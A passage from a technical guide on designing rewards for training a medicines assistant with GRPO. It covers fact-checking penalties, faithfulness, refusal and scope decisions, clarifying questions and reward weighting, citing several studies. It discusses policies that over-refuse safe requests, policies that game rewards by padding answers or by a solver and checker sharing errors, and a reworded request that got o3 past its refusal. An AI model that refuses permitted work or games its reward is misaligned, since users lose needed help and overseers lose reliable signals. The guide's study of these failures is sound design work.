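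The embedding comparison is risky for claims about medicines. "Leave at least four hours between doses" and "leave at least two hours between doses" differ by one word, so the system may treat them as the same claim. If one answer in a GRPO group gives the right interval and another gives the wrong one, the system can reuse the verdict "supported" for the wrong interval and give both answers the same credit for it.

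Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the cache can confuse similar dosages, and say that a noise filter in the reward deals with this. But the filter also groups claims by the similarity of their embeddings, and its formula doesn't treat numbers differently from words. A safer rule would reuse a verdict only if the medicine, numbers and units all match exactly. The medicines assistant can probably do without the embedding comparison, since looking up a formulary entry takes almost no computation.

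### Short answers and padded ones

Turning the labels into a reward is harder than it looks. Here are three invented answers to the question about alendronic acid.

| Answer | Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: take it once a week, on an empty stomach | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Useful: everything she needs, with a slip about storage | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Padded: the useful answer plus 20 claims about bone disease | 30 | 25 | 5 | 83% |

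Rewarding the share of claims that are true favours the short answer, which doesn't tell the patient to stay upright to protect her gullet from the tablet. Rewarding the number of true claims favours the padded answer, even if each false claim cancels a true one (the padded answer scores 20 points, the useful one 8 and the short one 2). Neither reward accounts for which facts the patient needs.

The policy can also hide an error with padding. If an answer makes two claims and one is false, adding eight true but trivial claims raises its share of true claims from 50% to 90% without correcting the false one.

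### Fact-aware training

The simplest way to combine the two graders is to subtract the share of bad claims from the rubric score. Dou and colleagues found that this encourages padding and makes the policy too cautious, so they changed the penalty in two ways.

The noise filter groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so the policy gains nothing by repeating a true fact in other words. It then weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. The fact penalty is

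fact penalty = −(weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (weight of all claims)

The weights are meant to penalize errors in the main diagnostic statements more heavily. But similarity to a sentence measures how closely a claim matches the answer's wording, which has little to do with how much harm the claim could cause. A false dose and a false storage tip, each in its own sentence, would get similar weights. The filtering also doesn't prevent padding with different facts, since 20 separate claims about bone disease would all pass through it.

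The team also made the size of the penalty depend on the rubric score:

reward = rubric score + g × fact penalty

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (rubric score − 0.85)))

The factor g is close to 0 for rubric scores below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and close to 1 above 0.95. This lets the policy learn medical reasoning before the penalty for false claims becomes large.

However, the formula can also penalise improvement. Suppose a fifth of an answer's claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain. At a rubric score of 0.80, the answer earns a reward of 0.78. If the policy raises the rubric score to 0.90 by making the answer more complete, but the share of refuted or uncertain claims stays the same, the reward falls to 0.72. An answer with a rubric score of 0.70 loses almost nothing for false claims, however many it has. An incomplete answer can still contain a lethal dose, so the developers of the medicines assistant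 penalise false doses at every rubric score.

Dou and colleagues tested the result on HealthBench questions.

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without fact-aware training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Fact-aware training roughly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims about as much but severely lowered the HealthBench score, so the two changes together seem worthwhile. The test used a stricter version of the training fact checker, in which GPT-5 extracted the claims and fresh searches replaced the cache. It would therefore catch errors that the small extractor or the cache missed, but probably not mistakes that the search-based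 checker makes in both training and testing.

The team also compared the refuted claims with the model's apparent internal knowledge. After fact-aware training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched an error in that knowledge, a higher share than before. Dou and colleagues conclude that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge and didn't teach it new facts. The medicines assistant would still need the formulary entry to correct such an error.

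### Rewarding relevance as well as truth

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) added a reward for relevance in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to discourage padding. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A reward based only on detail and accuracy would score that answer highly.

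Their reward is

F / (T + 1) + a × ln(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the last. The weights a and b set the value of detail and relevance.

Suppose the judge prefers the useful answer about alendronic acid to the starting model's answer, but doesn't prefer the short or padded one. With a at 0.01 and b at 0.1, the short answer scores 0.68, the useful one 0.94 and the padded one 0.84. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero, but it also lowers the short answer's share of true claims from 1 to 0.67. With a at 0.1, the scores are 0.78, 1.15 and 1.13, so the padded answer scores almost as high as the useful one.

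The experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed a similar pattern. Each row gives averages over six test sets, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Truth | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
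| Truth and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding truth and detail gave the best results on the factual measures but produced the answers that GPT-4o preferred least. The policy had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. For its main model, the team chose to reward truth and relevance, with no separate reward for detail.

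To check claims during training, the team used VeriScore, an existing program that extracts claims and searches Google for evidence. Running its steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, but the fact checker alone required 32 high-end graphics processors. The team says it didn't have people check the results because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer.

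### One verdict for the whole answer, after all

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) returned to giving each answer a single grade. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program selected the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a 32-billion-parameter language model checked whether the answer contradicted them. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Grading was two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because answers didn't have to be split into claims.

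With Qwen3-8B, this binary reward lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while training on VeriScore lowered it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness. The score fell from 54.7 to only 53.9 with the binary reward, but to 42.2 with VeriScore.

This comparison doesn't settle whether a binary reward is better than Meta's. Chen, Asai and colleagues appear to have used VeriScore without a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also found that answers became less helpful when the reward covered only factual accuracy.

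A binary reward should encourage very short answers, for the reason given at the start of this section, but on requests for biographies, almost everything the policy left out was false. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of true claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

The KL penalty seems to have kept the policy from cutting true claims too. In one set of runs, the penalty was too weak, and the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that contained few errors. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.003 solved the problem. The main 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 and the 4-billion-parameter model used 0.003, so a team would have to tune β for its own model.

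As it stands, the binary reward is unsuitable for the medicines assistant for two reasons. An invented side effect earns the full reward of 1 if no retrieved passage contradicts it. "I don't know" also earns 1, so only the KL penalty discourages the policy from abstaining on every question.

A checklist of facts measures more directly whether an answer is complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares one for each question before training and combines it with a general preference reward and a length penalty. The factual criteria in the pharmacists' rubrics already form such a checklist for each question. The rubric can therefore reward the facts the patient needs, while the claim checker penalises anything false that the policy adds.

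### True, or supported by the source

Fact checkers can test whether a claim is true or whether it is *faithful*, meaning that the retrieved source supports it. If the policy retrieves the entry for paracetamol and correctly adds from memory that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, the added claim is true but unfaithful. A faithful claim can also be dangerously wrong for the patient, as when the policy answers a question about a child by accurately copying the dose from the adult entry.

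Baichuan-M3's fact checker searches outside sources, so it mainly tests truth. For the medicines assistant, faithfulness is easier to check, because the grader needs only the retrieved entry. A pharmacist can also trace a faithful claim to its source. But the developers have to check separately that the policy retrieved the right entry.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *MedAgent-R1* that training can improve a model's answers while making its explanations less faithful. Their 7-billion-parameter model searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary in which each claim should cite a numbered passage, and finally gives its answer. They compared three versions:

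| | Imitation only | Reward for the right answer | Reward that also requires faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions right | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations | 56.3 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Safety score on the same conversations | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |
| Claims with no citation or no support from it | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Exam questions right after swapping in irrelevant passages | 61.3% | 69.4% | 58.5% |

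Rewarding a model only for correct answers raised HealthBench accuracy by 9.5 points. Safety rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the share of fabricated claims almost doubled. That share includes true claims without a citation, so it doesn't measure how many claims were false.

In one example, both reinforcement-learning versions recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. One version, which had been rewarded only for the right answer, retrieved a single guideline and then gave from memory a figure of 38% for empagliflozin's reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. An answer-only reward gives this response full marks, although the error could lead a doctor to overestimate the drug's benefit.

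The last row of the table shows how much each version lost when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The answer-only version lost just 5.2 points, so it must have been answering largely from memory. The faithful version lost 16.6 points, which is good evidence that it used the passages, but also means that retrieving the wrong formulary entry would harm its answers more.

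#### Requiring support for every claim

In the faithful version, a right answer earns credit only if every claim in the evidence summary has support. A small language model estimates the probability that a cited passage implies each claim, and a claim has support if this probability is above 0.7. If every claim has support, the faithfulness reward is the average of these probabilities. If any claim lacks support or a citation, the faithfulness reward is −0.5.

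Faithfulness has a weight of 0.5 in the total. With an average probability of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 from these two parts, and a wrong answer with equally good support earns 0.45. A right answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. Smaller terms reward relevant searches and subtract a penalty for each search, because citing many passages would otherwise raise the chance that one of them happens to support the claim.

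When the researchers kept the faithfulness reward but let unfaithful answers earn credit for reaching the right answer, the share of fabricated claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. Doubling the weight on faithfulness made the model hedge and slightly lowered its accuracy.

The fabrication rates are based on GPT-5.5's judgments, which physicians agreed with on 91.3% of 300 sampled claims. The safety scores are less certain because they come from the team's own version of HealthBench grading. Chen, Zhang and Cai note that their check can miss an omitted caveat. The medicines assistant could cite the formulary for every claim and still leave out the most important warning.

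### Hiding the answer from the checker

A language model that sees a confident answer beside the source may simply agree with the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *MARCH* by hiding the answer from the checker. A single 8-billion-parameter model plays three roles:

1. The Solver answers the question from the retrieved documents.
2. The Proposer turns the claims in that answer into pairs of questions and answers, such as "How many hours should she leave between doses?" and "Two".
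3. The Checker sees only the questions and the documents. It answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts.

The whole response receives a reward of 0 if every pair of answers matches and −1 if any pair differs. The team focused on numbers, which models often misquote even when the source contains them, and reports a substantial drop in false claims without using human labels. However, the Solver and the Checker share the same weights and are both rewarded for agreeing, so training could in principle teach them to make the same mistake.

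The medicines assistant's developers also hide the assistant's answer from the Checker, but they use a separate, fixed model for that role. For every claim about a dose or an interval, the Checker gives its own value from the formulary entry alone. A program then compares the numbers and units in the two answers, so four hours can't pass as two. An answer that gives no numbers would pass automatically, so the rubric also has to require the dose or interval whenever the patient needs it.

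## Deciding when to refuse, redirect or answer

An accurate answer can still be one the assistant should not give. If someone asks the medicines assistant how many sleeping tablets would make a flatmate drowsy without her noticing, a correct number could help the user drug her. The developers therefore need to reward the assistant for deciding correctly whether to answer, as well as for accuracy.

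A single "safety" score would confuse four cases that need different responses. The rewards in the table are invented.

| Case | Example | Wanted response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How many sleeping tablets would make my flatmate drowsy without her noticing? | A refusal with a brief reason and an offer of safe help | +1 for this, +0.3 for a bare refusal, −9 for useful instructions |
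| Harmless question with a risky answer | How much paracetamol can I give my two-year-old? | The right dose and any warning the parent needs | +1 for this, 0 for an honest "I don't know", −0.5 for a refusal, −9 for a wrong dose or a missing emergency instruction |
| Out-of-scope question | Can my employer ask what medicines I take? | A brief statement that this is outside its remit, and where to ask | +1 for this, −1 for an answer |
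| Irrelevant answer to a question within scope | Asked about ibuprofen with ramipril, the policy adds advice about salt | An answer to the question asked | The usual reward, minus 0.1 for irrelevant advice |

Refusing the first question protects the flatmate, but refusing the second leaves a parent to guess. A cautious grader might reward both refusals, because both questions are about doses that could hurt someone. An answer about employment law probably won't injure anyone, but the pharmacists haven't checked what the assistant knows about it. The question in the last row is fine and only the answer is faulty, so a refusal would be no better.

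Refusing the parent also earns a lower reward than abstaining for lack of knowledge. If both earned 0, the policy would get the same reward for refusing a difficult question as if it were forbidden as it would for admitting that it didn't know the answer.

*JT-SAFE* (Feng, Meng et al., 2025) separates some of these qualities in training a 35-billion-parameter model for China Mobile. One reward model rates each answer on a five-level safety scale, and others score whether it is correct and whether reliable evidence supports it. None of them covers scope, and the experiments don't compare separate rewards with a single score.

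### Why one reward for refusals fails

*Over-refusal* means declining a question that is safe and within scope. It is hard to avoid if every refusal earns the same reward. If a grader scores answers only for accuracy and helpfulness, the policy does best by declining whenever that fixed reward is higher than the average it would earn by answering.

| Question | Average reward for answering | Wanted | Refusals earn 0.5 | Refusals earn 0.7 | Refusals earn 0.92 |
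|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between paracetamol doses | 0.95 | Answer | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Ibuprofen with ramipril | 0.60 | Answer | Answers | Declines | Declines |
| Employer asking about medicines | 0.85 | Decline | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Tablets for the flatmate | 0.90 | Decline | Answers | Answers | Declines |

If the reward for declining is 0.5, the policy never declines. At 0.7, it declines only the ibuprofen question, which it should answer. Above 0.90, it declines both questions it should decline, but also every legitimate question that is moderately difficult for it. No fixed reward works, because how well the policy can answer a question is unrelated to whether it should answer.

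The rewards in the first table solve this by giving a refusal +1 for some questions and −0.5 for others. Only the difference between the rewards for refusing and answering matters, so the developers could instead leave every refusal at 0 and vary the reward for answering. Either way, someone has to label each question before training.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a version of this problem at OpenAI. The team trained a reward model on annotators' rankings of answers to safety-related requests, then trained a policy against it. The policy refused every safe request in their test set. The rankings contained too few bad refusals of safe requests, so the reward model hadn't learned that a refusal could be wrong. The team had to fix the data before continuing.

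### Rewarding refusals by rule

Mu and colleagues' method, rule-based rewards, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how to make the reward depend on the request.

1. Written rules assign each kind of request to one of three responses. A *hard refusal* is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for someone who asks about methods of self-harm, acknowledges the person's distress but doesn't provide the methods. The third response is to comply.
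2. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple descriptions fits the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental".
3. The rules rank combinations of these descriptions. If the request calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and compliance comes last. If the request is safe, refusing comes last.
4. The training program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

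To find the weights, the team used a language model to write four answers of known rank for each of 6,700 requests. For each pair of answers, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

If a polite refusal has a total reward of 0.2 and a judgmental one has 0.5, the loss is 1.3. The loss falls to 0 once the polite refusal's reward is at least 1 higher. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

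They then compared three policies in a human evaluation with 70 requests that called for a refusal and 283 that didn't.

| Safety training | Answers with no unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Annotators' rankings, after the repair | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal but didn't produce the safest model. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 96.0% of the rule-based model's answers were safe, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on the rankings. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model based on a score that gives safety and compliance equal weight, but designers of a medicines assistant have good reason to weight them differently.

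Larger graders also judged the descriptions more accurately, from 44% correct for the smallest to 94% for the largest, and over-refusal fell as the grader grew. When human annotators ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help anyone in another country. The medicines assistant's criteria for a good redirection therefore name the right national service.

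### Grading the answer instead of the request

Rules of this kind depend on classifying the request correctly, and small changes in wording can alter the classification. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. o3 refused a request for technical details about igniting fireworks, but answered in full when the same request was worded like an engineering problem.

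Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is *safe-completion* training. It grades what the answer contains, whatever the user seems to intend. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers something useful. With invented scores, the question about the flatmate works out like this:

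| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of tablets | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Declines, explains that secretly sedating someone can kill her, and offers help with the underlying problem | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gives no number but drops some hints | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores gives a fully unsafe answer zero reward and a useful refusal a higher reward than a bare one. But the last row shows that a slightly unsafe reply can still get the highest reward, which is a reason to make safety a condition that an answer must meet first.

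Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those two differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real requests on illicit subjects, without seeing OpenAI's safety rules.

| | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
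| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

In the matched pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe. The remaining errors tended to be less serious. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in an automatic evaluation of the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

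*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broad shift in post-training research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. This approach suits a medicines assistant, because the same question can come from a worried patient or a poisoner. If someone asks about taking sleeping tablets with alcohol, the assistant should explain that the combination can stop a person's breathing, but it doesn't need to give the amount that would sedate someone.

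Safe-completion doesn't cover the second row of the opening table, though. Under OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour, graders check whether an answer would make it materially easier to do harm. An answer that gives the wrong dose for a toddler doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so a grader with only those rules could give it full marks for safety.

### Training on written rules in law, finance and medicine

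Specialised domains often have professional codes and regulations long before they have examples of good refusals. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train a model directly on such a document. (The "policy" in the title is the document, not the model.)

A strong language model first writes requests that would break the rules. The model in training then acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the request and writes an answer, while the teacher also receives the rules. Training uses no reward. It moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, until the model behaves as if it had been given the rules. A filter selects the requests on which the rules change the model's behaviour most, by comparing the probabilities the student assigns to its own answer and to the teacher's.

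Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o rating the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5.

| Domain | Test | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | GuardSet-X | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance | GuardSet-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance | TRIDENT | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Medicine | MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |

The model still complied with 98.5% of safe legal requests and 99.3% of safe financial ones. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the financial figure to 85.6%. On medical exam questions, PolicyAlign reduced accuracy from 58.9% to 57.3%, while fine-tuning on examples reduced it to 46%. These results are good for a method that needs no human labels, but the harmfulness scores, just over 2 on both GuardSet-X tests, could be better. The tests also measure how the model handles bad requests, not whether it answers good ones correctly.

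The most useful comparison for reward design comes from Wu and colleagues' general safety tests. One baseline was GRPO with a reward model that had access to the rules. XSTest is a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Rules in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
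| Fine-tuning on examples | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with a rule-based reward model | 7.5% | 82.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

GRPO blocked nearly as many harmful requests as PolicyAlign but left more safe questions unanswered. Every method increased over-refusal, so teams should measure it before and after any safety training. The medicines assistant's developers could reasonably use PolicyAlign to teach the basic rules, then GRPO for accuracy and the difficult cases.

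### Treating a missing warning as a safety failure

Suppose a patient writes, "I've taken twelve paracetamol since breakfast. Can I wait until tomorrow to see someone?" The policy replies that this is more than the daily maximum, that too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and that people often feel well at first. The reply is true, on topic and allowed by the safety rules. But it doesn't tell her to get help now, and she may take "often feel well at first" as a reason to wait.

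A claim checker and a safety grader that searches for forbidden content would both pass this reply. Detecting the omission requires a criterion for what the answer must contain, such as HealthBench's criterion that the answer should advise calling for help in its first one or two sentences. The developers of the medicines assistant add such a criterion to every question the pharmacists have labelled dangerous, and a missing instruction carries a penalty of 9, the same as a wrong dose.

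If the instruction earned reward on every question, the policy would put the emergency number at the top of every answer and patients would soon ignore it. A needless instruction therefore costs 1. If the probability of an emergency is p, including the instruction is the better choice when

p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1

which means when p is above 10%. Raising the cost of a missing instruction to 99 would lower the threshold to 1%. Pharmacists can set the ratio by deciding how many needless trips to hospital they would accept to avoid missing one real overdose.

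GRPO can't train the model to give the instruction if all 16 of its answers to a question leave it out, so the developers first fine-tune the model on a few hundred pharmacist-written replies to emergencies.

### Keeping to the scope

The simplest way to set a scope is to write it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In *OFFTOPICEVAL*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers and medical appointments, that listed what each should and shouldn't answer. Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. The table gives English results for some of the 26 models in the study.

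| Model | In-scope questions wrongly declined | Out-of-scope questions wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% |

The best models followed the system prompt well, and newer ones may do better. The others either refused too many in-scope questions or answered too many out-of-scope ones. A test with only out-of-scope questions would have ranked Mistral first, even though it refused more than a quarter of in-scope questions. Most models also answered more out-of-scope questions when Lei and colleagues disguised them as in-scope ones.

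The team tried two additions to the end of each question. One was an instruction to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt. With it, Llama-3.3 wrongly answered 1.6% of out-of-scope questions, down from 30.3%, and wrongly declined 1.7% of in-scope questions, up only from 0.4%. But the same instruction raised the share of in-scope questions wrongly declined from 26.3% to 62.9% for Gemma-3 (27B), from 3.3% to 43.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 33.4% to 81.4% for Mistral in Hindi.

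The other addition asked the model to restate the question as briefly as possible before responding. This did less harm to the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which then declined 18.1% of in-scope questions. With Gemma-3, it reduced wrongly declined questions to 7.3% but raised wrongly answered ones from 5.8% to 36.2%. Prompt changes are easy enough to try first, but each one needs testing on the exact model and in every language that patients will use.

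These results probably understate the difficulty for the medicines assistant. A university exam question is obviously off-topic for a bank, but a question about a dog's tablets looks much like one about a person's.

### Pairing questions on either side of the boundary

To teach such distinctions, the developers write training questions in pairs that share a subject and some wording but need different responses.

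| Answer | Decline or redirect | Shortcut that the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|
| My dog knocked my tablets into a puddle. Can I still take them? | My dog is limping. Can I give him one of my tablets? | Redirect anything that mentions a dog |
| Will this hay fever tablet make me too sleepy to drive? | Can the police fine me for driving after a hay fever tablet? | Answer anything that names a medicine |
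| Will my sleeping tablets make me drowsy tomorrow? | How many of my sleeping tablets would make my flatmate drowsy without her noticing? | Refuse anything about sedation |

A policy that redirects every question mentioning a dog earns 1 on the limping dog question and −0.5 on the question about the tablets in the puddle, for an average of 0.25. A policy that recognises whose treatment the question is about can earn 1 on both. If the training set includes only the limping dog question from this pair, the shortcut earns the maximum reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to improve on it.

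In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs, on models that take both images and text. A version trained only to refuse out-of-scope questions refused 95.0% of them, but also 97.0% of in-scope questions. When training also penalised changes to the model's behaviour on in-scope questions, it refused only 0.5% of those and still refused 95.0% of out-of-scope questions. Activation steering differs from reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, but a reward that covers only in-scope or only out-of-scope questions has the same fault.

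When Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, safety and over-refusal rose and fell together. This ratio is therefore worth adjusting if a trial run produces too many unsafe answers or too many unnecessary refusals.

### Keeping the answer on topic

The developers grade scope and relevance separately because scope depends on the question and relevance depends on the answer. An explanation of employment law is relevant to the question about the employer but outside the scope of a medicines assistant. Advice about salt is within scope but irrelevant to whether a patient can take ibuprofen. A grader that checks only whether a reply is about medicines would wrongly accept the salt advice, and one that checks only whether a reply addresses the question would wrongly accept the explanation of employment law.

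The pharmacists' labels determine which questions are in scope before training starts. To judge relevance, a language model reads the question and answer together and marks any advice that doesn't help with what the patient asked. The ibuprofen rubric deducts 3 of 30 points for this, or 0.1 of the reward. The penalty should stay small, because irrelevant advice mostly wastes the patient's time and a large penalty would discourage useful detail.

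The relevance criterion also needs an exception for warnings. Suppose the patient who asks about ibuprofen mentions that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The current rubric penalises any advice on subjects other than ibuprofen and alternative pain relief, so an answer telling her to get urgent help would lose 3 points. The pharmacists rewrite the criterion to exempt warnings about symptoms or medicines the patient has mentioned.

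### When to ask a question first

If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give her son but doesn't say how old he is, the assistant should ask, because the dose depends on his age. Refusing would be unhelpful, and guessing could be dangerous.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench to test this skill. For one part of it, they took questions with known answers, had a language model remove important details, and listed what was missing. A second language model plays the user and reveals a detail only if the assistant asks for it. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on similar conversations, using these rewards:

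| What the policy does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | +1.0 |
| Gives a right final answer | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

The share of correct answers rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of final answers that the model gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

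The training also made the model ask questions when it didn't need to. On a separate test, the untrained model responded directly to every clearly specified task, but the trained one did so for only 62.5% of them. That figure is rough, since the reported percentages suggest there were only eight such tasks, but a drop makes sense because the reward penalises any answer before the last turn. That penalty suits only questions with missing details.

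A simpler reward can handle both. The developers could score only the final answer, keep the usual penalty of 9 for a wrong dose, and subtract 0.1 for each question the assistant asks. Suppose the policy gives the right dose 95% of the time when it knows the child's age, and 40% of the time when it has to guess.

| | Answers at once | Asks the age, then answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hasn't given the age | −5.0 | 0.4 |
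| Parent has given the age | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Asking for the age earns more than answering directly only when the age is missing. It also earns more than abstaining, which earns 0. This reward requires a simulated patient to reply during training, which slows each attempt. If this makes training too slow, the developers can grade the first reply alone and reward a clarifying question only where the pharmacists have marked a detail as missing. A detail counts as missing only if it could change the advice, so asking for the age would earn nothing if the formulary gave the same dosing interval at every age.

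In a possible emergency, the assistant should give advice before asking questions. It should tell the patient who has taken twelve paracetamol that she needs help now, and it may then ask when she took the last one. A first reply that only asks when she took it still loses the full 9 points.

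## Combining accuracy, safety and helpfulness into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each answer, but the medicines assistant's graders produce several. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × safety + w₃ × helpfulness

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. A high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, so the weights determine which trade-offs the policy will make.

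### Choosing the weights

Here are four invented answers to a patient's question, with their rewards at different safety weights. Accuracy and helpfulness split the remaining weight evenly.

| Answer | Accuracy, safety, helpfulness | Safety weight 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse but sound | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Full but dangerous | 0.8, 0, 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
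| Bare refusal | 0, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Good but slightly incautious | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The terse answer scores higher than the dangerous one only if the safety weight is above about 0.23. Above about 0.67, the bare refusal scores higher than the good answer, and the policy learns to refuse. A weight of 0.4 avoids both mistakes, but the dangerous answer still scores higher than the refusal. Reversing that order requires a weight above 0.47, so the acceptable range is 0.47 to 0.67.

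Sometimes no set of weights fits the experts' preferences. Suppose the pharmacists prefer a bare refusal to an accurate, helpful and dangerous answer (1, 0, 1), and also prefer the slightly incautious answer to a safe but vague one (0.5, 1, 0.5). The first preference requires a safety weight above 0.5 and the second requires one below 0.5, no matter how the remaining weight is split between accuracy and helpfulness. The two preferences are consistent because the pharmacists think the step from dangerous to slightly incautious matters more than the step from slightly incautious to fully safe. A scale that puts "slightly incautious" halfway treats those steps as equal. If it scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, any safety weight between 0.5 and 0.71 fits both preferences.

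Developers can estimate the weights from such verdicts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set out the calculation for safety rules. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss that trains reward models, but replaces the difference between two overall scores with a weighted margin:

margin = sum of weight × (score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

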